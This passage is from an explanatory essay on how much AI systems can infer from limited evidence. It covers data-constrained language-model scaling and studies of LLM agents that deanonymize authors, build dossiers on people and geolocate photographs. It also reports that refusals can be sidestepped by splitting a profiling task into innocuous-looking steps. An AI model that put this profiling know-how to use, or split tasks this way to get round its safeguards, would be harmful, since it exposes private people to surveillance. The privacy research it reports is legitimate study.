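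The discovery has some outside confirmation from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA briefed. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid, and *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also saw no immediate threat. US agencies used a slightly narrower phrase, saying the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). That wording would allow for an attack that needs large resources or works only on some targets.

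The most likely candidates are RSA and elliptic-curve systems, which most of the internet has used for public-key encryption and signatures. Post-quantum standards are meant to replace them, which would explain the advice to switch quickly. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said that he had been briefed and that people should assume the problem covers anything that uses either one. This is a strong hint, but it could also be cautious advice from someone who can't give details. RSA depends on factoring being hard. DeepTech reported that factoring had no efficient solution at the end of November, but this describes only what was public.

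The companies' plans suggest that they take the problem seriously. They had expected to spend several years moving their systems to post-quantum encryption, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. That would be far too slow if anyone with a fast computer could already carry out practical attacks, but the hurry is hard to explain if the weaknesses are as remote as the one in structured lattices.

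The delay matters to anyone relying on the affected systems, even if no attack is practical yet. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data so that they can read it once they have the means. The collected data usually determine the messages, so a better method could extract them years later. Waiting would not help against a one-time pad, because the intercepted data would not contain enough information to identify the message.

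## Training a language model when data run out

Developers of language models increasingly have more computation than data, whereas an eavesdropper usually has enough data and too little computation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computation spent on training grows fourfold each year, while the text on the web grows by 3%. For some languages the shortage is already severe. After filtering, one large web collection holds only about 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian.

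A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The training text is the evidence, and the hidden facts are the patterns that make some continuations more likely than others. In sparse PCA, researchers could save computation by collecting more data, but developers who have run out of text want to use more computation to make up for the lack of data.

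### Why the amount of text sets a floor

Researchers measure a model by its loss on text it did not see in training. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 3.43 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 31 equally likely tokens. Loss depends on the test text and how it is split into tokens, so losses from different experiments are not directly comparable.

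A scaling law predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of text. The best-known one, the Chinchilla law of 2022, has separate terms for the two:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens, each used once. $E$ is the uncertainty that would remain even with unlimited text and an unlimited model, since nobody can predict every word that people write. The invented but realistic formula $L = 1.7 + 400/N^{0.34} + 400/D^{0.28}$ gives the following losses.

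| Parameters | 200 million tokens | 2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.36 | 3.46 |
| 1 billion | 3.94 | 3.04 |
| 10 billion | 3.75 | 2.85 |
| 1 trillion | 3.63 | 2.73 |
| Unlimited | 3.60 | 2.69 |

A larger model reduces only the middle term. With 200 million tokens, no model can reach a loss below 3.60, but a model with 100 million parameters can if it is trained on ten times as much text.

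In this formula, ten times as much text lowers the loss by 0.90 whatever the size of the model. But *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that when text is scarce, more text helps larger models more, presumably because a small model cannot learn what the extra text contains. The paper tested models of five sizes on four amounts of text. A formula that links the two terms fitted the results with about a third of the original formula's error. It still has a minimum loss for each amount of text, 3.31 for 100 million tokens and 2.83 for 400 million.

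### Reading the same text again

Developers can also use more computation by training on the same text several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how much this helps. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and another of the same size made one pass over 178 billion. The first model's loss was only 0.5% higher, although it was trained on a quarter as much unique text.

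They summarised their results with a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth. If $U$ is the number of different tokens and $R$ is the number of passes after the first, the equivalent amount of fresh text is

$$D' = U + 15\,U\left(1 - e^{-R/15}\right)$$

| Passes | Worth this many times the original text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 64 | 15.8 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

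Four passes are therefore nearly as good as four times as much text, but gains fade quickly after about 16. The formula also overestimates the benefit of many passes, because it assumes that another pass never does harm. In practice, a model eventually overfits, memorising accidents of the training text and getting worse at predicting anything else. Some of Muennighoff and colleagues' models overfitted, including some trained for 44 passes.

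Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition by comparing models trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. Repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones on average after about five passes, or about ten if the model was small for the amount of training. About a quarter of the runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text.

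Larger models overfit after fewer passes over the data. With a billion different tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. With half a billion tokens, the loss on the fitted curves was lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, and using more computation for a larger model or more passes raised it.

The order in which the model saw the text also mattered. Repeating one portion several times before moving on to the next gave a much higher loss than going through the whole text repeatedly, even though the model saw every token equally often either way.

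### Stronger regularisation and ensembles

Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout, so the limit they found might come from the recipe rather than the text. Kim and colleagues tested this by giving their models only 200 million tokens of web text and as much computation as they could use. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

They then increased the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the model's parameters slightly towards zero at every step. Patterns that occur in many documents push the parameters back up more strongly than coincidences in one document do. Weight decay therefore acts much like a prior that favours simple explanations. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, larger models always did better, and the loss followed

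$$L = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

with $N$ in billions. A model with 10 billion parameters would already be within 0.005 of the floor at 3.43.

Kim and colleagues got below that floor by training several models from different random starting points and averaging their predictions. This resembles Bayesian prediction, which averages the predictions of every possible explanation, weighted by posterior probability. Separately trained models tend to learn different patterns, and an ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than a single model of any size could reach.

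| Method, with 200 million tokens | Estimated best loss |
|---|---|
| Standard settings | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number and size of models | 3.17 |

To reach a loss of 3.17 with standard settings, a developer would need 5.17 times as much text, or about a billion tokens. That figure relies on extrapolating to unlimited computation, first in the number of models and then in their size. The largest reduction in the text needed that Kim and colleagues measured was a factor of 3.75, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each. A single model of that size reduced it by a factor of 2.09. The five models took roughly ten times as much computation as the single one, because there were five times as many models and each made about twice as many passes over the text.

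Running the final model need not take more computation. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained one model on a mixture of that text and the original. That model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage at an eighth of the size.

### Diffusion language models

Most language models are autoregressive, which means they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model instead learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens. Each pass over the data hides a different set, so the same sentence gives the model a new prediction task each time. A 20-token sentence gives an autoregressive model only 20 prediction tasks, but it has about a million possible sets of hidden tokens.

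Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 autoregressive models and 100 diffusion models on up to 100 million different tokens. The best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes through the data, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. Diffusion models did worse when computation was limited. The computation they needed to catch up grew as $U^{2.174}$, where $U$ is the number of different tokens, so ten times as much text required about 150 times as much computation.

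Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found a similar advantage at a larger scale. A diffusion model trained on 500 million different tokens performed about as well as an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion. They estimated that diffusion models need more than 100 times as much training computation as autoregressive models to reach their best performance, and at least 16 times as much computation to generate text. Diffusion models also overfit after enough passes over a small enough text.

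Both comparisons probably used too little weight decay for the autoregressive models. Xu and colleagues repeated the test on 100 million tokens with models of 257 million parameters.

| Weight decay | Autoregressive loss | Diffusion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

With strong weight decay, autoregressive and diffusion models performed about equally well. The autoregressive models had a small lead, but it may not be real because the figures for diffusion are upper bounds. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It attributes most of the benefit of diffusion to the random hiding of tokens and reports that autoregressive models can match it with suitable regularisation. Ni and colleagues had tried hiding tokens from autoregressive models, which helped but did not close the gap, while Prabhudesai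 and colleagues had seen no benefit from it. Neither group had combined it with strong weight decay. When Xu and colleagues did, the benefit was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text, but each step took roughly twice the computation.

So other methods can provide most of diffusion's apparent advantage with less compute. The evidence comes from small models, and a difference might reappear in larger ones.

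### What more computation has bought

The largest savings so far come from Slowrun, a benchmark that allows 100 million tokens and unlimited computation. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.8 billion parameters. They saved a copy of a model every two passes through the data, and between copies they briefly raised the learning rate so that the next one would differ. Each new copy learned from the predictions of the one before. Finally, they combined the copies, choosing the weight of each by how well the combination predicted a small set of text that none of them had trained on.

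With 256 passes in total, this cut the text required by a factor of about 12, compared with 10 for an ordinary ensemble of eight models. With 960 passes, the factor rose to 12.9, so nearly four times as much computation reduced the text required by only about another 7%.

Another approach is to have a language model rewrite the training text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, generated 32 rewrites of each document in a collection of 200 million tokens. Adding the rewrites to the original documents made training 1.48 times as data-efficient. Lengthening each document with generated explanations instead raised this to 1.80 times. But the rewriting model, Llama 3.1 8B, had already learned from far more text than the collection contained, so some of the gain may come from its knowledge. The paper argues that this doesn't explain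 all of the gain. The earlier work on ensembles gives some support for that, because a model with 300 million parameters improved when it trained on text from another model of the same size that had seen only the same data.

| Method | Different text, in tokens | Data saved | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, one model | 200 million | 2.1 times | 8 passes |
| Strong weight decay, five models | 200 million | 3.75 times | About 10 times that of one model |
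| Hidden tokens added to strong weight decay | 200–400 million | 1.3 times | About twice as much per step |
| Diffusion, against a weakly regularised model | 500 million | 3 times | Over 100 times as much |
| Weighted copies, 256 passes | 100 million | 12 times | 256 passes |
| Weighted copies, 960 passes | 100 million | 12.9 times | 960 passes |
| Rewrites by a larger model | 200 million | 1.5–1.8 times | 32 generated passages per document |

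These factors use different baselines, so they can't be ranked or multiplied together. The Slowrun figures look especially large partly because the benchmark's reference recipe is weak. Even an ordinary ensemble achieves a 10-fold data saving relative to that recipe.

The experiments also used far less text than developers use for leading models. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that the proportion saved stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the methods would still help at larger scales. Their fitted curves level off at a loss of about 1.9 with unlimited text, but the curve from Xu and colleagues levels off at about 0.3, so forecasts far beyond the tested range are unreliable.

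Better methods lowered the estimated floor for the same 200 million tokens from 3.75 to 3.17, so the earlier floors were limits of the methods. Nobody knows how close the best methods are to the information limit for this text.

### Information that a limited learner can use

The usual measures of information ignore the cost of computation, so they do not describe what a real model can learn from a text. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that takes this cost into account. They consider every program $P$ that can assign probabilities to the data $X$ within a time limit $T$, and choose the one that minimises

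$$|P| + \text{average of } \log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the number of bits needed to specify the data given the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity, which is the amount of structure a learner with this much time can extract, and the second is the amount of information that still looks random to that learner.

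Take four files of a million bits each.

| File | Structure a fast learner can extract | What looks random to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 alternating | Almost none | Almost nothing |
| Coin flips | Almost none | A million bits |
| Output of a secure generator with a secret 256-bit key | Almost none | About a million bits |
| English text | A lot | A lot |

The third file comes from the kind of generator that cryptographers build from one-way functions, and it shows why the time limit matters. A learner with limited time does best to treat the file as coin flips, but with unlimited time, someone could find the 256-bit key and describe the whole file with that key and a short program. English is different because grammar, common phrases and facts about the world all help to predict it, and a program that contains them is long.

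Epiplexity can exceed the length of the rules that produced the data. In Conway's Game of Life, a few rules determine how a grid of cells changes from step to step. A learner with enough time can just apply the rules, but one with less time benefits from learning about the shapes that form, such as "gliders" that travel across the grid. Describing these shapes takes more space than stating the rules. AlphaZero similarly learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules, without any human games.

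In these cases, computation replaced data completely because the rules were known, so the computer could generate as many examples as it needed. No such rules exist for the facts in a body of text. A model can reorganise the information in its training text, which is probably why training on its own output can help, but more computation will not supply a fact that the text does not determine.

Finzi and colleagues roughly estimate epiplexity as the area between a model's loss curve during training and its final loss. If the loss fell in a straight line from 9 bits per token to 5 over a billion tokens, the estimate would be 2 billion bits. This measures how much structure the model absorbed, but not whether that structure is useful for any particular task.

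### Learning from scratch and learning after broad training

Nearly all of these experiments start with a model whose parameters are random and encode nothing about language. Learning a new task after broad training is a very different problem. Suppose we give a trained model two examples from an invented language, in which the plural of "dax" is "daxon" and the plural of "blick" is "blickon", and prompt it for the plural of "wug". It can produce "wugon" because it has already learned how plurals and suffixes work. An untrained model would learn almost nothing from the same two examples.

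Broad training gives the model a prior, so the examples only have to distinguish among the rules that remain plausible. If a thousand rules are equally plausible under that prior, ten bits of information are enough to identify the right one. Without broad training, the model would also have to learn from the examples what a rule of grammar looks like.

In one experiment, Kim and colleagues took Llama 3.2 3B, a model already trained on a large amount of general text, and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text.

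| Further training | Average score on three mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, standard settings | 30.6% |
| 4 billion tokens, better settings and repeated passes | 35.8% |
| 4 billion tokens, ensemble of eight | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, standard settings | 39.2% |

The ensemble, trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, did slightly better than a model trained on 73 billion. Part of the difference comes from better settings, which might also have improved the other model. The experiment shows that additional computation can still reduce the amount of data needed after broad training. But 4 billion tokens, though little by the standards of language models, is far more than a few examples, so the experiment does not show how few observations a model needs to learn something new.

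The claim that a very capable system could infer hidden facts from very little evidence is mainly about a system that has already learned a great deal from broad training. The floors in data-limited scaling laws don't refute this claim, because they describe what it takes to acquire that prior knowledge. Language models acquired theirs from an enormous amount of human writing, and AlphaFold acquired its own from decades of solved protein structures. How much prior knowledge helps depends on the hidden fact. It helps a great deal with a new suffix, which resembles many others, but not at all with a randomly chosen encryption key.

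If the claim is instead about a system with no earlier knowledge, the relevant comparison is training from scratch. In those experiments, large amounts of extra computation have replaced between about a quarter and nine-tenths of the text, but the models still needed at least 100 million tokens.

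## Identifying people and places from text and photographs

AI models are trained on a great deal of text and images by and about particular people and places, so they can sometimes infer a comment's author or a photograph's location from evidence that most people would consider too slight. This ability is directly relevant to the claim that a capable system needs very little evidence.

### The 33-bit calculation

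Identifying one of the 8 billion people alive takes about 33 bits of information ($\log_2(8 \times 10^9) \approx 32.9$). A clue that fits a fraction $p$ of people provides $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so rarer clues provide more. Using the 2007 world population, EFF, a US digital-rights group, calculated that living in Moscow provides 9.3 bits and living in a postal district of Louisville, Kentucky, with 452 residents provides 23.8.

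Suppose that someone's anonymous posts reveal five facts. The shares below are invented.

| Clue | Share of the remaining people who fit | Bits | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in a certain city | 1 in 8,000 | 13.0 | 1,000,000 |
| Is a woman | 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 500,000 |
| Is 34 years old | 1 in 70 | 6.1 | 7,143 |
| Works as a vet | 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 7 |
| Was born in Portugal | 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.07 |

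The five clues total 36.7 bits. We would expect 0.07 other people to fit all of them, so there is about a 93% chance that the writer is the only person who does.

The bits can be added because each share is measured among the people who fit all the clues above it. If the city were in Portugal and 90% of its residents had been born there, the last clue would give 0.15 bits instead of 6.6, and about six people would fit. Mentioning a university degree would add no information, since all vets have one. Clues give more information when they rarely occur together. Nationality gives an average of 5.26 bits, but Cook (2017) points out in *Toxic pairs, re-identification, and information theory* that nationality and religion together can be surprisingly informative.

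Facts can carry enough bits on average to identify a person without identifying everyone. Cook estimates in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* that a US postcode, sex and date of birth together carry 29.7 bits if they are independent, enough to distinguish about 870 million combinations. That is more than three times the US population in 1990. Yet Latanya Sweeney found from that year's census that the three facts together were unique for only 87% of Americans, because some combinations fit several people and many fit nobody.

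Identifying someone by name also requires a source that links the clues to a name. Hayes (2014) writes in *Uniquely Me!* that nobody can prove a match is unique without a complete register of the population, so identification is probabilistic.

### Inferring personal attributes from comments

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad study of how well language models infer personal attributes from ordinary writing. The researchers collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and asked nine models to guess eight attributes of the writers. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, the best of the models, inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers often make this unusual turn.

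| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

The overall figure was 85.5%, or 95.2% if any of three guesses could count. The table shows how often GPT-4 agreed with Staab and colleagues, who inferred the "correct" answers by reading the profiles and may sometimes have been wrong about the writers. They spent about 112 hours on this and, unlike the models, could use search engines and see which forum each comment came from. GPT-4 was about 240 times faster and cost about a hundredth as much. A check for memorised comments found only a few common quotations and web addresses.

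A guess provides fewer bits than a stated fact. If men and women are equally common and errors are equally likely in both directions, a guess about sex that is right 97.8% of the time provides 0.85 bits, by the formula for a noisy parity. In a simulation, GPT-4 chatted with bots playing invented people and tried to draw out personal details. Its guesses about their sex were right 67.9% of the time, so each provided only about 0.09 bits.

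### Matching anonymous accounts

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify a particular person from clues like these. It measured precision, the share of proposed matches that are correct, and recall, the share of people sought whom the system matches correctly. A system can raise its precision by answering only when it is confident, but this lowers its recall.

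In one test, researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. These people had publicly linked their two accounts, so the researchers could check the matches. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers before the search. At 99% precision, the system found 45.1% of the people. An older method that compares lists of attributes, such as employers and cities, found 0.1%.

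Recall fell slowly as the number of candidates grew.

| Candidates | Bits needed | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 68% |
| 89,000 | 16.4 | 55% |
| 1 million | 19.9 | 45% (extrapolated) |
| 100 million | 26.6 | 27% (extrapolated) |

The amount of evidence mattered more. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split the activity of each of 9,781 Reddit users into two artificial accounts and tried to match the accounts by the films they discussed. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users who mentioned only one film in both halves and 48.1% for those who mentioned ten or more.

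They also gave an AI agent with web access edited summaries of posts by 338 Hacker News users. It correctly identified 226 of the users and named the wrong person for 25, and it cost one to four dollars per user. In a test on partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published, it appears to have identified 9 of 33 scientists, although nobody could fully verify those matches.

Most of these results probably overstate the risk to people who try to stay anonymous, because people who link their accounts publicly are likely to be less careful about what they reveal.

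### Naming the author of a single text

Writing style also provides clues. The blogger dynomight argues that if a person's style contains at least 29 bits of information, enough of their writing will identify them.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access and no list of candidates. Their largest test used 15,136 peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so no model could have memorised the answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews.

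A text's subject matter provides some of the evidence about who wrote it. For 34 recent papers about language processing, Claude Opus 5.5 named one of the authors 12% of the time from five topic keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. In a separate set of published reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who did not.

Fable 5.2 did better with longer texts, naming the author for 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. The amount a person had written elsewhere made an even larger difference. The model gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments overall, 69% when the commenter had more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, and 2% when they had none.

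A list of candidates acts as a prior, reducing the information needed to identify someone. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on the conference's public list of reviewers, its accuracy at identifying who wrote each of 2,000 sampled reviews rose from 55% to 76%. Picking one name from the list takes 11.8 bits of information, compared with 33 bits to pick one person from the world's population. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers were not on the list.

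A list of possible authors doesn't much help a model that doesn't know how they write. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) gave small open models a text and the names of possible authors. The best model was right 43.3% of the time with three names and 8.0% with fifteen, compared with 33.3% and 6.7% for random guessing.

Larger models can find evidence that people miss. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that even short scientific texts contain signs of authorship that human reviewers cannot reliably detect, including when all the candidate authors are experts in the same field.

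### AI agents and private investigators

In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compiles a dossier on a person from online sources anyone can query. They compared it with three private investigators on 88 questions about seven consenting volunteers, on topics such as family, relationships and home address. Antipov (2026) reports these details in a Russian news article on the work, *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*.

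| | Average cost per volunteer, in dollars | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | 284 | 55% |
| Agent, small budget | 16 | About 55% |
| Agent, larger budget | 70 | 78% |

The agent answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could. In one dossier, it worked out a home address from the family's email domain, which abbreviated the street name and house number. The investigators could use paid databases and AI tools, but they could not interview witnesses or visit places as they normally would. The sample of seven volunteers was also small, so the difference in cost is more convincing than the exact scores.

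### Locating photographs

A circle with a radius of 10 km covers about 1/470,000 of the Earth's land. Locating a photograph to within 10 km would therefore take about 19 bits of information if it were equally likely to have been taken anywhere on land. Real photographs need fewer bits because people take most of them in cities and at popular sights.

*Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how often models' guesses fell within various distances of the right place. The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the paper's own system, GeoSkill. Im2GPS3k is an older set of photographs, and EarthWhere comes from *Where on Earth?* (2025), which collected 810 images from around the world.

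| Within | Bits, if all land is equally likely | GPT-5.2, Im2GPS3k | GPT-5.2, EarthWhere | GeoSkill, EarthWhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 18.9 | 32.6% | 14.5% | 18.7% |
| 25 km | 16.2 | 37.8% | 18.0% | 19.4% |
| 200 km | 10.2 | 48.8% | 26.5% | 32.5% |
| 750 km | 6.4 | 62.2% | 40.5% | 45.3% |
| 2,000 km | 3.6 | 76.7% | 61.5% | 78.8% |

GPT-5.2 came within 10 km more than twice as often on the older set of photographs. Some of those photographs may have been in its training data, or the older set may be easier, and we can't tell which from these figures. GPT-5.2 is about a year old, so the best current models may do better.

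Many cameras store GPS coordinates in the image file, and using them would make a test of inferring location from photographs meaningless. The benchmark IMAGEO-Bench therefore forbids the use of embedded coordinates and outside tools, according to *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025).

*Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that commercial models were especially good at locating photographs like those people post on social media. The fully open IDEFICS models placed at most 5% of photographs within 1 km of where they were taken on any of the paper's four test sets.

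Specialised systems had already overtaken expert humans at locating street-level panoramas. In 2023 PIGEON, a system from Stanford, won all six of its games against one of the world's best players of GeoGuessr, a game based on this task.

### Why these inferences need little computation

At a billion checks a second, a program could check one fact about each of the world's eight billion people in eight seconds, and one about every square metre of land in about 41 hours. No computer could come close to checking every 256-bit encryption key.

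The candidates can also be considered individually, because an anonymous comment usually has one author and a photograph has one location. A patient, by contrast, can have any combination of 600 diseases. Each clue rules out some candidates, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of candidates. In the Hacker News test, a quick comparison reduced the 89,000 accounts to a shortlist, so the slower models had to examine only a few accounts.

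The difficult part is knowing what a clue implies, for example that a hook turn suggests Melbourne. The model had already learned these links in training, much as AlphaFold learned its prior from solved protein structures. Desai and colleagues tested how much extra computation could make up for missing knowledge. They asked Fable 5.2 how familiar it was with each of 216 Reddit accounts, then varied how much it reasoned before naming the author of a comment.

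| Familiarity with the account | Correct, low effort | Correct, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7.7% |
| A little | 8.0% | 38.2% |
| Moderate | 69.7% | 84.9% |
| High | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Extra reasoning helped most with accounts that were slightly familiar to the model, presumably because it let the model combine weakly memorized details. It made almost no difference for very familiar accounts. For unfamiliar accounts, the model failed to identify more than nine in ten comments even at maximum reasoning effort.

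### Confident errors and base rates

A mostly accurate result can still contain damaging mistakes. Antipov reports that nearly 97% of the participants who reviewed their dossiers from Paleka and colleagues found at least one error, although a detailed check of 20 dossiers found only about 3% of the claims to be false. If 3% of claims are false, a dossier with 100 claims has a 95% chance of containing at least one false claim, so the two figures are compatible. In one case, the agent identified the Facebook page of a participant's cat as the profile of the participant's sister.

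The best models' stated confidence is a fairly good guide to whether their answers are right. On the public texts in the study by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 was correct 87% of the time when its stated confidence was at least 25%. Only 0.3% of its answers were both wrong and given with a confidence of 80% or more, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker open model.

When models lack evidence, they often fall back on common answers. Desai and colleagues also asked models which company's AI had written various texts. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was right for 59% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 0.2% of those from eight less prominent developers, because it mostly answered with a well-known name. Guesses about demographics can go wrong in the same way. If 70% of a forum's users are men, always guessing "man" is right 70% of the time but adds no information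 about any particular user.

Models can also rely too much on what a user tells them. *GeoContext* (2026) gave models a photograph and a nearby place as a hint. For photographs that were hard to place without help, the hint was typically 2.2 km from the true location and so were the models' answers, so the models seem to have added nothing to the hint. For photographs with clearer clues, the typical error was 0.75 km. The paper also found that models sometimes confirmed false claims about where a photograph was taken.

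Matching accounts is harder still when the person sought may not be among the candidates. If a fraction $\pi$ of the people sought have a matching account, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi (t + w) + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $t$ is the share of those people whom the system matches correctly, $w$ is the share whom it matches to the wrong account, and $f$ is the share of people without a matching account whom it matches to someone anyway. Suppose $t$ is 50%, $w$ is 2% and $f$ is 1%. Precision is 96% if everyone has a match, 33% if one person in 100 does, and 0.5% if one in 10,000 does.

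Lermen and colleagues estimate that, even in the one-in-10,000 case, their method could find 9% of the people who have a match at 90% precision. This would require $f$ to be at most about one in a million, but they tested only 5,000 people without a match, too few to establish such a low error rate. The estimate is therefore much less well supported than their results from tests in which everyone had a match.

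### Defences

Removing one clue can make a writer much harder to identify, but it is hard to notice which details are clues. If the writer in the 33-bit example had not mentioned being a vet, about 71 people would fit the other clues.

Staab and colleagues ran their Reddit comments through a commercial tool that deletes places, names, dates, organisations and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Local expressions and habits can reveal where a writer lives even when the text names no place. The tool worked best where the text stated an attribute outright, cutting accuracy across the attributes they tested from 85% to 44%. In the cases human readers had found hardest, accuracy fell only from 69% to 62%, although there were few of these.

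Another defence is to have an AI model rewrite the text. Desai and colleagues used Google's Gemini 4 Argon to disguise the author's style while keeping the meaning, then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name the author.

| Texts | Correct before rewriting | Correct after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews never made public | About 41% | About 15% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Research papers | 34.7% | 31.4% |
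| Stories by authors the model knew very well | 94% | 81% |

Rewriting did little for research papers, probably because the ideas and references that identify the authors have to stay in.

AI companies could also train their models to refuse. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers used it through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but for only 14 through the developer interface. Lermen and colleagues doubt that companies can block this kind of misuse, because someone can split the task into steps that look like ordinary summarising and searching. Deleting old posts may keep them out of future training data, but it does not remove what existing models have learned from them.

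## Deducing the laws of physics from three frames of a falling apple

A model that recognises a city from a street corner has already learned from a vast number of photographs and captions. The best-known claim about inference from little evidence concerns a system that starts with hardly any knowledge of the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, made the claim as the moral of a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). He wrote that a "Bayesian superintelligence" with a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple.

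The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern that looks like a binary message. Within hours, people notice that neighbouring groups of 32 bits resemble each other and that the pattern roughly repeats after 16,384 bits, so the message must be a grid 512 groups wide. The grid has 4.2 million bits and takes a month and a half to arrive. A second grid comes ten years later, followed by more.

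After the first grid, two theories remain: the grid is either a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, a simple pattern generated by rules. The first 128 bits of the second grid rule out the leading automaton theories. The third grid shows how the objects' motion is changing, so the physicists have to revise their theory substantially, and by the fifth they know almost exactly what to expect. Yudkowsky argues that our civilisation would think of general relativity if it had ten years to study each frame of the apple, and that a superintelligence could do the same work much faster.

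### Two readings of the claim

Yudkowsky hedged the claim by writing that general relativity would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but that the system would be considering it directly. He added that the system might guess the theory from the first frame if it also saw a bent blade of grass.

On a weak reading, the system thinks of the theory and notices that the apple's motion is consistent with it, while on a strong reading, the frames give it good reason to believe the theory. An early defence, *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, relies on the weak reading. It cites a Cornell University program that worked out laws of motion from measurements, and argues that if narrow programs can make simple discoveries far faster than people, a superintelligence is more likely to manage a hard one.

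*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (titotal, 2023) is the best-known criticism of the strong reading. titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, takes the passage to mean that Newtonian gravity would rank near the top after three frames, and that general relativity would be fairly likely after one frame of the apple and one of the grass. This goes beyond what Yudkowsky wrote, but titotal reads it this way because a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations, so writing them down is no achievement unless the system can tell that they are worth using.

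### Solomonoff induction

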